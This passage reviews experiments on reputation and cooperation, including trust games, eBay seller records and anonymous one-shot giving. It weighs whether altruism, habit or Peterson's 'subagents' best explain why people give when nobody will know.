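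In 2004, Iris Bohnet and Steffen Huck compared fixed partners, strangers with records and strangers without records in a trust game, where one player decides whether to rely on another who can then betray her. Both a fixed partner and a record made people more trusting and more trustworthy than they were among strangers without records.

Nowak and Sigmund review other experiments in which players decide whether to give money to each other and never meet the same person twice. Players cooperated more when they learned what a partner had last done, and more still when they also learned the score of the person the partner had given to or refused. Many players more than doubled their giving when they knew that others would hear of it. In one experiment, players who gave more tended to earn slightly less, but in another, frequent givers often earned the most, though only after about a dozen rounds.

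Resnick later measured the value of a record in a field experiment published in 2006. He and three colleagues, one of them an established eBay seller, auctioned matched lots of vintage postcards, some under the seller's usual name and others under new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name. This is close to what the theory of dues predicts, since the seller and the goods were the same and only the record differed. In a second test, one or two negative comments did not lower what buyers would pay a new seller, perhaps because they already distrusted newcomers.

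### Why people give when nobody will know

A causal reasoner who cares only about the money should keep it in an anonymous one-shot game, yet many people in these experiments give. Capraro and Halpern report one explanation from David Rand and his colleagues, who argue that people learn strategies that work in daily life, where they usually meet the same people again, and use them by default in the laboratory. Another explanation is that people care about others, in some cases enough that giving is the best act under causal decision theory.

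People could also give because they are unsure whether a game is one-shot. Suppose Ruth thinks she might meet Carl again, in which case δ is 0.9 and he follows grim trigger. The calculation is the same as when she was unsure whether a regular partner followed grim trigger, so she should give if the chance of further rounds is above about 6%. But this assumes that Carl is ready to cooperate. In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman objects that repeated games have many equilibria, so people would do better to learn the local norm than to cooperate automatically.

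Comparing one-shot with repeated games helps to separate reputation from concern for others. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) made this comparison and found that neither was enough to explain the results. Some people cooperated in single games, where they had no reputation to build, and cooperation in repeated games was higher than altruism could account for. In studies of giving, many people likewise give more when others will hear of it, but some still give when nobody will.

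Simple altruism does not easily explain why players in Shafir and Tversky's experiment cooperated more often when they did not know the other player's choice. Knowing that choice doesn't change how much cooperating helps the other player, so someone who cooperates for that reason should do so in both cases.

A 2006 experiment by Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes separated concern for others from concern about their opinion. Participants had $10 to share with someone who did not yet know about the game. They could instead leave with $9, in which case the other person would get nothing and never hear of the game. About a third left. Someone who cared only about the two payoffs would have stayed, and either kept all $10 or kept $9 and given the other person $1. Almost nobody paid to leave when the recipient would never learn where the money came from.

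The best evidence for habit comes from changing people's experience before they play. Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand first had participants play repeated dilemmas in which cooperation either could or could not be an equilibrium. Those who had played dilemmas where it could were more generous afterwards in one-shot games with strangers. The researchers assigned participants at random, so prior differences in how much they cared about others can't explain the result. The effect did not appear among people who, by a separate measure, relied little on rules of thumb.

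Evidence from time pressure is weaker. Rand and colleagues found that people contribute more to a shared fund when they must decide quickly, as expected if cooperation were a habit. Twenty-one laboratories repeated the experiment in 2017 and found almost no difference between hurried and delayed decisions. A difference of about 10 percentage points appeared only after they excluded the many people who had missed the time limits, and the hurried and delayed groups that remained may have differed in other ways.

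An explanation based on habit must also account for why people don't cooperate more in long relationships. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) note that people sometimes cooperate in one-shot dilemmas and sometimes cooperate too little when the game is likely to continue. People could make both errors if they habitually played both kinds of game the same way. But Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people learn to respond to the probability that the game will continue, so such a habit should weaken with experience.

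The philosopher Martin Peterson has suggested that the same "subagents" within a person meet repeatedly even when two people meet only once. This could give a causal reasoner like Ruth a reason to cooperate, but only if what one part of her does today affects what her other parts do later. For example, if refusing to give to a stranger would make her less able to keep promises to herself, she could lose more than the 1 she saves. Her case would then resemble that of the one-boxer whose first lapse would end a profitable habit.

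None of these experiments tests that suggestion directly. Subagents would know what Ruth had done whether or not anyone else did, so they can't explain why people give more when others will hear of it. They might explain some of the giving that remains when no one else will hear of it, but so might altruism or habit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test whether people who keep rather than give in an anonymous game later become less reliable at carrying out their own private plans, and whether people who expect this to happen give more.
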